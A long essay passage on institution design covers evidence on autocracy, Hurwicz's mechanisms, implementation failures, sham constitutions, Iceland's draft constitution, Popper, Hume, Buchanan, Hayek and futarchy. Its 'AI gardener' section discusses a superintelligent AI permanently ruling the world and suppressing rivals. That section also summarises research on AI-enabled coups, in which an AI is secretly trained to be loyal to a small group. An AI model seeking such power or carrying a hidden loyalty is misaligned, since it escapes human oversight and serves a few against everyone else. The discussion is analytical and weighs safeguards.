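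Those averages don't show that one-man rule caused the slower growth. Blattman and colleagues therefore followed countries as they changed from one kind of government to another, allowing for how their economies had been doing beforehand. In three of the seven combinations of measures they tried, one-man regimes did significantly worse than both democracies and other autocracies. Autocracies with strong institutions never differed significantly from democracies. Part of the difficulty is that the standard measures disagree about which regimes count as one-man rule, even in the case of China under Mao.

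Knutsen (2018) used records going back to 1789 and also found signs that single-party autocracies grew faster than one-man regimes. They grew faster than monarchies too, which weakens the case for relying on a king. Growth also varied more among autocracies than among democracies, so some autocrats will preside over spectacular growth. People remember them better than the ones who presided over stagnation, which helps explain why the idea of a benevolent autocrat stays popular. Easterly and Pennings note that debates about autocracy and development often draw on famous cases such as Deng Xiaoping in China and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore.

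These studies can't directly test a ruler with no rivals, because none of the countries had one. But concentrating power brings a real government closer to Alexander's monarch, and nothing here suggests that doing so improves growth.

### Guarding the guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal joked that a husband can't keep his wife faithful by posting guards, because nobody guards the guards. If each guard needs another, the chain never ends. In Plato's *Republic*, written about five centuries earlier, Socrates' companion Glaucon took the opposite view, that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

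Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the Nobel prize in economics for work on designing rules, tried to settle the matter in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He started by separating the game a designer wants people to play, which has only legal moves, from the "true game" they actually play, which also includes illegal ones.

In the fish farm example, every owner filters under a $300 fine, and none can gain by switching to another legal move. But an owner who can bribe the inspector with $200 does better by bribing than by filtering. The designer's equilibrium doesn't hold in practice because it ignores a move that people can make. Hurwicz said that enforcement succeeds when the true game makes illegal moves less attractive than legal ones.

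He then described several ways to achieve this without an endless chain of guards. Voters can act as the top guardians by removing officials who tolerate corruption, which gives their successors a reason to behave. Ambition can also lead unelected officials to fight corruption. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until judicial officials had them arrested in a sting operation. The arrests advanced the judicial officials' careers.

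A third solution is a circle of three guards. The first protects the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. This stops a guard from stealing alone, but all three might agree to steal together. If they split a treasure worth 90 equally, each would get 30. A reward of 40 for reporting the others would make such a pact hard to keep, though somebody outside the circle would have to pay it and arrest the thieves.

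Finally, some people with enough power or respect to influence others won't break the rules even when they could profit from it. Hurwicz called them "intervenors" and thought they were rare but did exist.

He concluded that Juvenal was wrong to imply that guarding the guardians is impossible, though he accepted that it sometimes fails. But his solutions are little help to the subjects of an absolute monarch, who has no voters to fear, no promotion to seek and no other guard watching him. The subjects can only share Glaucon's optimism and hope that the monarch happens to be an intervenor.

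### The AI gardener

Alexander thought that even a good monarch would eventually fail, because his country would still have to compete with others. It might ban dangerous weapons research or protect its workers from ruthless employers, but foreign armies and companies would pressure it to abandon those policies. He compared a well-run society to a walled garden and argued that no wall would be high enough. The only lasting solution, he wrote, was to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values."

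His candidate was an artificial intelligence much smarter than people. He expected such a machine to design a smarter one, which would design one smarter still. He thought this would happen so quickly that a single AI might get far ahead of everyone else and permanently suppress any rival. If that AI shared human values, it could protect them from competition.

An AI could meet the conditions for an unincentivized incentivizer better than any king. If machines did the work of its soldiers and officials, it would need no coalition. It also wouldn't grow old, which would remove an important safeguard. In an Econlib (2005) post about the danger of a lasting world dictatorship, the economist Bryan Caplan observed that the worst totalitarian regimes had been fairly short-lived. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Chinese life became more normal after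 Mao's death. Nobody could expect an AI with bad goals to die and leave power to a milder successor.

Hanson, who had defended competition against Alexander, objected to putting any single system in charge of the world, partly because systems decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he pointed out that large computer programs become harder to change as programmers add features, until someone replaces them. Laws become similarly tangled, older companies grow more slowly, and empires fall. Industries and ecosystems keep renewing themselves because new companies and species replace old ones, but a world government would have no rival ready to replace it.

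Hanson presented this as a question for research, and asked whether keeping a global system simple might be enough to prevent decay. The comparison with software may not apply to an AI that can rewrite itself, but such an AI could rewrite itself badly, and there would be no independent system to reveal its mistakes.

His second worry was self-destruction. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, he imagined someone whose mood changes every month and who dies if it ever turns suicidal. If the risk is one in a thousand each month, that person has only a 37% chance of living 83 years, or about a thousand months. The same calculation applies to a world government whose leaders might make a fatal decision. With ten independent powers that each run this risk and can't destroy one another, the chance that at least one survives is about 99%.

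The argument depends mostly on that last condition. If any of the ten could destroy all the others, everyone would survive only if none of them ever made the fatal decision, and the chance of that is about one in 22,000. One of Hanson's readers similarly suggested that a world government might reduce the number of people able to start a nuclear war. Another replied that governments have protections against passing moods, such as elections years apart.

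The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the opposite case to Hanson's. In a passage that *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Civilization would almost certainly have been destroyed unless governments had become much better at policing and at acting together globally. So whether rivals make the world safer depends on how far the damage from one group's mistake can spread.

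Hanson's third objection was that a world government might stop people from settling other planets and stars, since distant settlements would be hard to control. Such settlements could also become the independent rivals that a single ruler lacks.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he said he had missed a danger. He had assumed that a world government would be too clumsy to last long. But he had also invented futarchy, in which people choose goals and betting markets help choose the policies to reach them, and he hoped it would make governments far more competent. A competent world government told to preserve itself and keep people happy might prevent rivals from forming while its population lived comfortably and shrank to nothing. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggested that weak government may be a large part of why past societies faced so much useful competition. A very capable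 AI would make this worry more serious, because it would be better at achieving any goal it had, including a bad one.

### Could good values survive without a gardener?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the best recent argument for some kind of gardener. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) asked whether good values would lose to worse ones even after people had learned to make AI do what they want. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, recorded some reasons they might, from a shorter version of the talk. For example, making an AI share human values may take longer or cost more, and moral rules may forbid moves that would help win.

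Carlsmith worried most about "locust-like" values, which favour growth and power for their own sake. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. The locusts reinvest everything and grow by 2% a year. The other group spends a tenth of its gains on art and looking after people, so it grows by 1.8%. After a thousand years the locusts have seven times as much as the other group, and after five thousand, about 18,000 times as much.

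But the other group would be growing too, and its smaller size would be fatal only if the locusts could take what it has. If defending territory is much easier than attacking it, both groups could last indefinitely. A patient group might also invest everything for a while and spend more later, although people who postpone what they care about for a thousand years may forget why they wanted it. Carlsmith saw a trade-off between goodness, control and competition, because anyone with enough power to stop the locusts would also be dangerous.

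Researchers also know less about the alternative to a gardener than Alexander's confidence suggests. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge called Alexander's essay foundational but thought that a world with trillions of AIs had been explored too little. He said people understand the single-ruler scenario better because everything depends on giving one AI the right values. That makes a single ruler easier to analyse, but not necessarily safer. Competition among early humans helped produce people who love their children and keep promises to friends, but nobody yet knows what competition among AIs would produce.

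### Who builds the gardener?

Even if a gardener would never be corrupt, it would first have to be built by people who have rivals and must satisfy investors and governments. If one AI could get far ahead of the others, as Alexander hoped, each group of builders has a reason to hurry, in case a group with worse values gets there first. Alexander blames incentives for the world's problems, but he needs builders who can resist extremely strong ones. This looks like the inside/outside fallacy, unless he can explain why the builders would be different.

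Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a closely related danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. If AI could do those jobs, one person or a small group might take over a country with little human help. They might also secretly train an AI to be loyal to them while it appeared to serve everyone. In the terms of selectorate theory, the winning coalition could shrink almost to nothing, because the ruler would rely on AI instead of human supporters.

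A king can be kind for ten years and then cruel, or leave his throne to a worse son. Building an AI gardener would help with this problem of motive in one way, because its builders could try to write down its goals and test its behaviour before giving it any power. But they couldn't test how it would behave as the unchallenged ruler of the world without making it one, and a mistake at that point might be permanent.

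The builders would also have to decide which human values the gardener should protect. Hanson asked how specific these values would be, since hardly anyone wants to preserve today's taste in music forever, while a goal as broad as survival would leave out most of what Alexander wanted to save. If well-meaning Europeans had built a gardener in 1700, it might still be enforcing their views on slavery and marriage. The builders could let people's values change, but they would then have to specify which changes count as progress and which as the losses the gardener exists to prevent.

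Hurwicz's methods could help while several groups can still restrain one another. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and sharing access to the most powerful ones, so that no small group could use them alone. Rival companies and governments would have to agree on these measures and enforce them before any gardener existed. If they succeeded, they would already have escaped one of the most dangerous traps that the gardener was supposed to free them from.

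## What happens to a reform between decision and practice

Even a sincere ruler has to rely on other people to carry out a decision. In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration announced about $23 million in grants and loans for Oakland, California, where unemployment was high among black residents. The agency would help pay for an aircraft hangar, a marine terminal and other projects, and the companies that used them would hire local people. It hoped to create about 3,000 jobs. *The EDA in Oakland*, a later review of the case, notes that the money was available, local leaders seemed to favour the plan and there was little open conflict. After several years, almost none of the plan had been carried out.

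Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in *Implementation*, first published in 1973, looked for the reason and found no one to blame. The causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character." The airline that was going to lease the hangar asked for more money when building costs rose. The Navy objected that the marine terminal would get in the way of its planes. Nearly everyone liked the programme in principle, but they had other work and different ideas about what was urgent.

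### Seventy agreements

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 points at which the programme needed a decision. Several organizations often had to approve the same decision, so the programme needed 70 agreements in all. If the agreements are independent and equally likely, the chance of getting all 70 is the chance of getting one, raised to the 70th power.

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 |
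|---|---|
| 80% | about 1 in 6 million |
| 90% | about 1 in 1,600 |
| 95% | about 3% |
| 99% | about 49% |

For the programme to have a 90% chance of success, each agreement would need a 99.85% chance. Delays add up too. If each agreement took three weeks and had to wait for the one before, the last would come after four years.

Many federal programmes work, so something must be wrong with a model that makes it amazing, as the book's subtitle puts it, that they work at all. Bowen (1982) argued in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* that the model left out what people do to get agreements. They ask again after a refusal, combine several requests into one package, build momentum so that early supporters bring in later ones, or cut the programme down.

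Suppose a programme needs 70 agreements, each with a 95% chance of being granted, and an official who is refused can ask once more with the same chance. Both requests for an agreement fail only 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%), so the chance of getting all 70 rises from 3% to 84%. If the official can combine the 70 agreements into ten packages, each with a 95% chance, the programme succeeds 60% of the time without any second requests.

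Asking again works best on people who were busy or badly informed the first time, and does little to persuade those who would lose from the programme. If each person has a 1% chance of never agreeing, the programme's chance of success can't rise above 49%, however often the official asks. Packaging can also backfire, because someone who dislikes one item may reject all seven.

The planning scholar Ernest Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, pointed out that nobody had measured the probabilities. So the arithmetic can't give the odds for a real programme, but it does explain how a plan can fail even when every person involved is likely to cooperate, which is easy to miss if one looks only for opponents.

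The hangar eventually opened in 1973 through persistence, but seven years is a long time for an unemployed person to wait. Pressman and Wildavsky thought the agency had made its task harder than necessary by paying for buildings first and hoping that jobs would follow. It could instead have paid employers part of the wages of each unemployed person they hired. That would have needed fewer agreements, and the agency would have spent money only when someone got a job.

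### The same contract from two employers

The Oakland case can't show whether a different organization would have done better with the same plan, but an experiment in Kenya came close to testing this. Earlier trials had found that schools could raise test scores cheaply by hiring extra teachers on short contracts, who could lose their jobs if they performed badly. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would fund such teachers.

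In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) studied 192 crowded state primary schools across all eight of Kenya's provinces. They randomly assigned 64 schools to get a contract teacher through the Ministry of Education, 64 to get one through the charity World Vision, and 64 to get none. The ministry and the charity offered identical contracts of up to 17 months.

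In World Vision's schools, the programme raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle to ahead of about 57% of pupils. In the ministry's schools, the estimated gain was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These figures are adjusted because pupils in the ministry's schools happened to have higher scores before the experiment began. Without the adjustment, the gains under the two employers were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.12. Adjusting for earlier scores is normal practice, and Bold and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tampered with the random draw. Still, the result would be more secure if it didn't depend on the adjustment.

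The ministry's teachers were no less qualified than World Vision's and, if anything, had more education. But they waited an average of three months for late pay, compared with two months for World Vision's teachers, and were less likely to have had a monitoring visit. Scores improved less where pay came later.

Politics probably mattered too. In October 2010, before the experiment had produced any results, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union sued and later called a strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The deal didn't cover the teachers in the experiment, yet 38% of the ministry's teachers thought the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of World Vision's. A short contract is supposed to make teachers work harder because they might lose the job, but it won't if they expect a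 permanent one. Bold and colleagues estimated that the gap between the ministry and the charity was about half as large where the ministry's teachers had no contact with the union or with the 18,000 new teachers. Nobody assigned that contact at random, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

The experiment also tested different versions of the contract. The ministry did best when it hired teachers centrally, paid them the higher of two salaries, and trained the schools' management committees, which included parents, to supervise the teachers. Scores then rose by 0.53 standard deviations, though only four schools were in this group. The national programme left out the training, and the tested version most like it had the worst results. The ministry may therefore have been able to run a good version but chose a different one for the national programme.

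### When the evidence was too good

A policy can also disappoint because the original evidence exaggerated its benefits. Since about 2010, many governments have set up units to test "nudges", small changes in how officials present a choice, such as a reminder or a clearer letter. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared all 126 trials by two of the largest such units in the United States, covering 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals. A nudge increased the share of people who did what it encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials.

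DellaVigna and Linos estimated that about 70% of the gap came from selective publication, since journals are more likely to print striking results. Differences between the kinds of nudges explained most of the rest, so poor work by officials probably accounts for little of the gap.

As a simplified example, suppose every nudge has a true effect of 1.4 points, but the trials are small, so their estimates typically miss by about 4 points in either direction. An estimate must then exceed about 7.8 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only estimates above that threshold, the published effects will average about 9.5 points. A city that adopted one of these nudges and carried it out perfectly would get less than a sixth of the effect it expected.

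### What cities did with their own results

Cities may not adopt a reform even after testing it themselves. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied 73 trials that 30 American cities ran with a national nudge unit between 2015 and 2019. The successful nudges should have been easy to adopt, because they were cheap, local officials had helped to design and approve them, and the evidence came from the cities' own residents. Yet when the researchers followed up with the 67 city departments involved, they found that the cities had adopted only 27% of the nudges.

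The trial results made surprisingly little difference to which nudges cities adopted. According to the figures Collins cites in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, cities adopted 30% of the nudges that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that seemed to have done harm. They adopted 38% of the third with the largest effects and 17% of the third with the smallest, but with so few trials this difference could be due to chance. Collins's explanation, which he calls cynical, is that running a trial is exciting and using the results is dull.

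Whether a city kept a change depended most on whether it had altered a message it was already sending or created a new one. Cities kept about two thirds of the changes to existing messages and about one in eight of the new messages. When an official rewrites the annual tax letter, the new wording is already in the file when the next year's letters go out, whereas a special postcard is sent again only if someone remembers it, finds the money and arranges another mailing.

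DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so the higher cost of new postcards compared with new wording doesn't seem to explain it. They concluded that the main reason was inertia. Researchers and practitioners had expected the evidence to matter more than it did.

Inertia was enough to make these nudges disappear, even without opposition. A reformer can use the same inertia to protect a change by building it into work officials will do next year anyway.

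### Telling mayors what works

Leaders sometimes fail to adopt a good policy because they haven't heard about the evidence for it. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested this in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021) at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers. Trials elsewhere, including in Peru, had found that such letters persuaded more people to pay.

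About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. The research team phoned local officials 15 to 24 months later to ask whether their municipalities were sending reminders. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% were. Attending the session raised the chance by about 10 percentage points, though the effect could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points. Since most invited mayors did not attend, the average gain across all invited municipalities was only about 4 points.

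Mayors who couldn't run for re-election were about as likely to adopt the letters as other mayors, so a wish to win the next election doesn't seem to explain the result. But this policy was easy to sell because reminder letters cost little, bring in money and aren't politically sensitive, and the mayors had already told the researchers that they wanted more revenue. Hjort and colleagues noted that it was still unclear whether information would have the same effect on harder and more expensive policies. In a separate experiment with 764 local officials, about a quarter didn't change their estimate of a policy's benefits after learning a study's result, although some of this may be due to rounding.

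### Half a reform

Governments can also carry out a difficult reform imperfectly and still do a lot of good. In *Building State Capacity* (2016), the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the introduction of payment cards with fingerprint checks for pensioners and workers on a public jobs scheme in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The government agreed to introduce the cards in a random order across an area with about 19 million inhabitants, so the researchers could compare places that got them early with places that got them late. After two years, only about half of the payments in the early places used the new system, but workers on the jobs scheme there got their wages faster than in the late places, and less of the money went missing.

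Carrying out half of this reform was still worthwhile because each card helped the person who held it. Other reforms work only if every part is carried out. In the earlier example of the polluting monopoly, breaking up the company without also taxing pollution made things worse than doing nothing. A designer who expects officials to carry out only part of a plan should therefore ask what each part would do alone.

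Carrying out a reform faithfully can also do harm. Some Tanzanian officials registered existing settlements as new villages instead of following Nyerere's plan, which may have spared the residents a forced move.

These cases give no reason to assume that officials will carry out a plan as written, but they make the odds partly predictable. A change is more likely to succeed if it fits into an existing routine, and less likely if it needs many separate agreements or threatens an organized group, as Kenya's contracts threatened the teachers' union. The sceptic is right that any design depends on people inside the system to carry it out, but this is a much bigger problem for some designs than for others.

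### Copying the outside of an institution

Officials may also complete the visible part of a reform and stop there. *Building State Capability* (2017), by Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, calls this "isomorphic mimicry", by analogy with harmless snakes coloured like venomous ones. A government copies the laws, job titles and organization charts of countries whose institutions work well, but the new institution doesn't do the job. Uganda is one of Andrews's examples. In the late 2000s the monitoring group Global Integrity scored its anti-corruption laws 99 out of 100 but their enforcement far lower.

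This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A foreign lender can check within a week whether a country has passed a procurement law, but may need years to find out whether officials are taking fewer bribes. If the lender releases money when the law passes, the government has a strong reason to pass it and a much weaker one to reduce bribery. Its officials may believe that better practice will follow.

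In a 2010 study of budget reforms in 31 African countries, Andrews found that governments were better at preparing budgets than at carrying them out, and better at passing laws than at following them. Reforms had gone further where a few people in a central ministry could make the change themselves than where many people in different offices had to change what they did. This is roughly what one would expect from Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic.

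Copied institutions sometimes work. In the 1870s Japan modelled its new police on those of Paris and its postal service on Britain's, and both became effective organizations. The Japanese adapted what they copied, for example by spreading small police posts through neighbourhoods and villages. So a borrowed form doesn't prove that a reform exists only on paper. Finding out requires checking whether the organization does its job, such as whether the postal service delivers letters.

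### Constitutions that promise too much

The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, freedom of the press and protection from arbitrary arrest. Over the next two years, Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people. In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg tried to measure how common such gaps are by comparing the rights in each country's constitution with how far its government respected them over three decades.

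By their definition, a constitution is a sham if the government breaks the promises in it, whatever the country's overall record. Suppose one constitution lists ten rights and the government respects four of them. Another lists only two, but the government respects both and six more besides. Only the first is a sham, and citizens under the second are freer even though their constitution promises less. Australia is somewhat like the second case, since its constitution contains few explicit rights but Australians enjoy many.

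A designer cannot assume that writing down a right will change how a government behaves. In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Versteeg found little sign that constitutional bans on torture or guarantees of free speech led governments to behave better. Rights to form unions, to form political parties and to practise religion seemed to have more effect. Chilton and Versteeg argued that unions, parties and churches have members, money and lawyers, so they can resist a government that ignores their rights. A victim of police torture usually has none of these. It is hard to be sure which came first, though, because countries with strong unions are also more likely to put union rights in their constitutions.

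Even an empty promise can be useful as a standard. On 5 December 1965, the Soviet Union's Constitution Day, a small group of dissidents gathered in Moscow's Pushkin Square with a banner calling on the government to respect its own constitution. They wanted an open trial for two arrested writers. The police broke up the gathering within minutes, and a court later sent both writers to labour camps. But the demonstrators had found a way to criticize the government in its own words, and other dissidents used it for the next twenty years.

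### Iceland's unfinished constitution

Iceland came unusually close to adopting a new constitution drafted by citizens. After its three main banks collapsed in 2008, many people blamed the political system. *Constitutional Reform Revisited* (Ólafsson, 2025) describes what followed. In 2010, almost 1,000 randomly selected citizens met to discuss what values a new constitution should express. Voters then chose 25 people from 522 candidates to draft it. The Supreme Court annulled the election because of technical faults, such as ballots that could have been traced to individual voters. Parliament then appointed the same people to a Constitutional Council, except for one who declined.

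The council decided to write a complete new text rather than propose a few amendments, though only 15 of its 25 members voted to start this way. It still took much of the substance from the existing constitution, which dated from 1944 and descended from a Danish one of 1849. Members posted successive drafts for public comment, and journalists abroad called the result the world's first "crowdsourced" constitution. According to the Constitutional Council (2011), every member approved the final bill on 27 July 2011, less than four months after the council started work.

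In October 2012, more than 60% of voters in Iceland's consultative referendum wanted the bill to be the basis of a new constitution. Parliament never voted on it. A constitutional change there needs the approval of two successive parliaments, with an election in between. In the spring of 2013, party leaders who feared that the bill would fail agreed to postpone it. The government then lost the election, and the next government was not interested in the bill.

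The Oakland programme needed 70 agreements from people who mostly had no objection. Iceland's bill needed only a few agreements, but from politicians, whose power some of the drafters had openly wanted to limit.

Ólafsson blames both parliament and the council. Parliament gave the council almost no instructions and had no plan for dealing with its bill. The council avoided contact with parliament while it worked. Some council members believed they spoke directly for the nation, and later insisted that parliament should pass the bill essentially unchanged. Other scholars blame business interests, above all the fishing industry, because the bill declared natural resources to be the property of the nation. Ólafsson replies that the debate never got as far as clear opposition to particular proposals. But that doesn't rule out the industry's influence, since a group that can keep a bill from coming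 to a vote doesn't need to argue against its clauses.

Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens and 33 politicians and considered one question at a time. It recommended allowing same-sex couples to marry, the government called a referendum, and 62% of voters approved the change in 2015. Including politicians did not guarantee that recommendations would be adopted, and the government rejected or ignored many of the others. But it meant that some members of parliament had helped write the proposals and could defend them there.

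Icelandic politicians have since tried smaller changes. A set of three amendments failed in 2016, and another bill ran out of time in 2021. The government that took office after the 2024 election hasn't made the constitution a priority. People still argue about the 2011 draft. In a June 2026 opinion column, *Stóra Stjórnarskrármálið*, Guðmundsdóttir (2026) complained that well-known people and activists had written it while the country was still in shock from the crash. The draft's supporters collect signatures and run effective campaigns, but in a 2021 survey fewer than 10% of voters ranked constitutional reform among their three most important issues. Ólafsson concludes that the activists are too few to revive the draft but strong enough to block any alternative.

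## Designing rules, running trials and repairing as one goes

The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) would have preferred Ireland's convention, which took one question at a time, to Iceland's council, which wrote a whole constitution. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued for piecemeal engineering, which means reforming one institution at a time and correcting mistakes as they appear. He agreed with the sceptics that people had consciously designed only a minority of institutions, but he thought reformers should study how the rest work and could change them.

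Popper's main argument was that it is harder to learn from a reform that changes many things at once. If a government changes ten laws together and unemployment rises, any one of the ten or any combination of them could be responsible, which makes 1,023 possibilities. A government that had changed one law would have a much better idea of what to reverse. Popper also thought that larger changes would bring more surprises, so people with a plan for everything would end up improvising anyway.

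He added that people agree more easily about evils such as hunger than about what a perfect society would look like. A plan for a perfect society may take generations to carry out. Its rulers will be tempted to silence anyone who changes their mind about it, and if they do, they will stop hearing about their mistakes.

This approach avoids Hayek's charge of contradiction because it doesn't fix the final result in advance. It also needs much less knowledge than a complete plan. But small steps can stop at a local optimum, as they did with the polluting monopoly. Popper partly answered this problem by allowing bold reforms, including constitutional ones, as long as people could keep track of the effects. Four towns could try the four combinations of monopoly and tax. But trying every combination of ten reforms would take 1,024 towns, so someone must first suspect which institutions affect each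 other.

Some changes can't be gradual. At five in the morning on 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The country changed only one institution, as Popper advised, but had to change it everywhere at once.

The best-known image of repair without a fresh start comes from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who in 1921 compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. Whenever they remove a beam, they must replace it immediately, using the rest of the ship for support. Neurath added that "the ship can be shaped entirely anew, but only by gradual reconstruction," though people often quote the image as advice to be modest. He also supported planning, and in 1919 he had run Bavaria's central planning office and tried to socialize the state's whole economy.

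Neurath's sailors all want to stay afloat, but a government minister may prefer to keep a failing policy rather than admit that it is failing. Popper hoped politicians would learn to look for their own mistakes. The American psychologist Donald Campbell was less hopeful in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), where he described "trapped" administrators who have promised that a reform will work and can't risk an honest test of it. He suggested that they publicly commit to solving a problem and say in advance that they will try something else if the first attempt fails. That would help, but opponents could still call a failed first attempt a waste of money.

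### Rules for knaves

Popper thought people should ask how to organize institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage, rather than who should rule. David Hume had given an answer in 1741, in his essay "Of the Independency of Parliament". He wrote that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave who cares only about his private interest. Hume found it strange that this maxim should be "true in politics" but "false in fact." His explanation was that most people care about their reputation, but party members can win their colleagues' approval by serving the party, and soon stop caring what anyone else thinks.

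James Madison turned this into a method in the fifty-first *Federalist* paper (1788), writing that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A president who wants to keep his own powers will veto a bill that hands them to Congress, and Congress needs two thirds of each house to override him. This arrangement doesn't require anyone to love the constitution, but it does require politicians' ambitions to be tied to their offices. Levinson and Pildes objected that those ambitions are tied to parties instead.

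Rules designed for knaves can also make people act like knaves. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting apparently now thought they were paying for a service. A large enough fine would presumably have worked, as it does on the fish farms, so a designer who replaces goodwill with a penalty needs to set it high enough.

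James Buchanan built a theory of how people might choose such rules in the first place. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), he and the economist Gordon Tullock separated the choice of rules from the choices people make under them. Suppose 100 households must decide how many votes it should take to approve shared building works. The fewer votes a project needs, the more often a household will have to pay for something it opposes. The more votes it needs, the more time everyone spends bargaining. With some invented yearly costs for each household, the choice looks like this:

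| Votes needed | Cost of projects it opposes | Cost of bargaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | $60 | $10 | $70 |
| 75 | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| 100 | $0 | $120 | $120 |

Here the households would do best to require 75 votes. If losing a vote did ten times as much harm, perhaps because the majority could take people's homes, they would do best to require all 100. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that there is nothing special about a simple majority.

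They thought people could agree on rules more easily than on particular projects, because nobody knows which side they will be on in future votes. This makes the rule-makers' motives less of a problem but doesn't remove it, since, as O'Flaherty and Bhagwati objected, rule-makers have interests too. Requiring agreement also gives a veto to anyone who benefits from the present rules. Buchanan accepted those rules as the starting point because "We start from here". That is realistic, but in 1787 it would have let slave owners veto abolition, and slaves would have had little reason to accept that.

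### Hayek drafts a constitution

Hume followed his own advice by publishing "Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth" in 1752, which set out a detailed scheme of parishes, counties and senators. He said a wise ruler would fit any innovation to "the ancient fabric" as far as possible. More surprisingly, Hayek also wrote a model constitution, in the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979).

Hayek thought that because existing parliaments both made general laws and ran the government, they used the law to win support from interest groups. He proposed a separate assembly for each job. People would vote for the law-making assembly once, in the year they turned 45, and would choose members their own age. Those members would serve fifteen years and could not stand again, so they would have no need to please a party or trade favours for support. A second assembly, much like today's parliaments,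 would run public services but have to obey the first assembly's laws. A constitutional court would settle disputes between them.

Critics have replied that this makes Hayek a constructivist too. He has a reasonable defence, because his scheme leaves open what people will do under the rules, and he had accepted that a spontaneous order could rest on designed rules. He also said he didn't want countries with a firm constitutional tradition to replace it with his model, though he thought the model might be useful to new states. But no tradition had ever tested an assembly whose members were all between 45 and 60. Hayek designed it in the way he had warned others against, by asking what a legislature was for and which arrangement would serve that purpose.

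Legislators who never face another election, like judges with life tenure, are free from pressure but equally free to follow their own prejudices, so the design is weak just where he expected it to be strong. The parties he wanted to weaken control the parliaments that would have to adopt his plan.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson's futarchy leaves even the choice of laws open and designs the procedure for choosing them. He set it out most fully in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013). It works in five steps:

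1. Elected representatives decide how to measure national welfare. The formula might combine income, health, leisure and the state of the environment.
2. Someone proposes a policy.
3. Two betting markets open. Both trade an asset that will later pay, say, $1 for each point of measured welfare. The first market cancels all trades and refunds the money if the policy is not adopted, and the second does so if it is.
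4. If the price is clearly higher in the first market, the policy becomes law.
5. Years later, officials measure welfare and the surviving bets pay out.

Suppose the asset costs $62 in the market that assumes adoption and $58 in the other. Traders expect the policy to raise welfare by four points, so it becomes law. Someone who expects a score of 66 can buy at $62 and make $4 if she is right. This gives her a reason to reveal what she knows without anyone having to find her first. A lobby could try to push the price up, but that would give other traders an easy profit. When Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders to distort prices in a 2006 experiment, the prices were no less accurate, because the other traders allowed for the manipulation.

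Two people who disagree about rent control could both support futarchy, each expecting the bets to prove them right. But one of them will be disappointed, and the system will last only if the losers still prefer it to fighting.

The prices can also mislead for a more technical reason. Suppose a government rescues banks only in a crisis, when a rescue raises welfare from 35 to 40. In normal years it does nothing and welfare is 60. The asset will then cost about $40 in the market that assumes a rescue and $60 in the market that assumes no rescue, so the rescue will look harmful although it helps. This happens because traders can infer something about the state of the country from the policy's adoption. Hanson replies that the prices alone should decide, at a time when traders know as much as officials do. A government could also settle a few decisions by lottery and count only the bets on those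 decisions, but it would occasionally have to enact a policy that everyone expected to do harm.

Many useful policies also have effects too small for this method to detect. A reform that improved welfare by 0.01% would move a $62 price by less than a cent, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

Voting on values isn't simple either. Suppose one voter ranks health first, then leisure, then income. A second ranks leisure first, then income, then health, and a third ranks income first, then health, then leisure. Two of the three prefer health to leisure, two prefer leisure to income, and two prefer income to health. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result, as the French mathematician Condorcet's 1785 work on such cycles implies.

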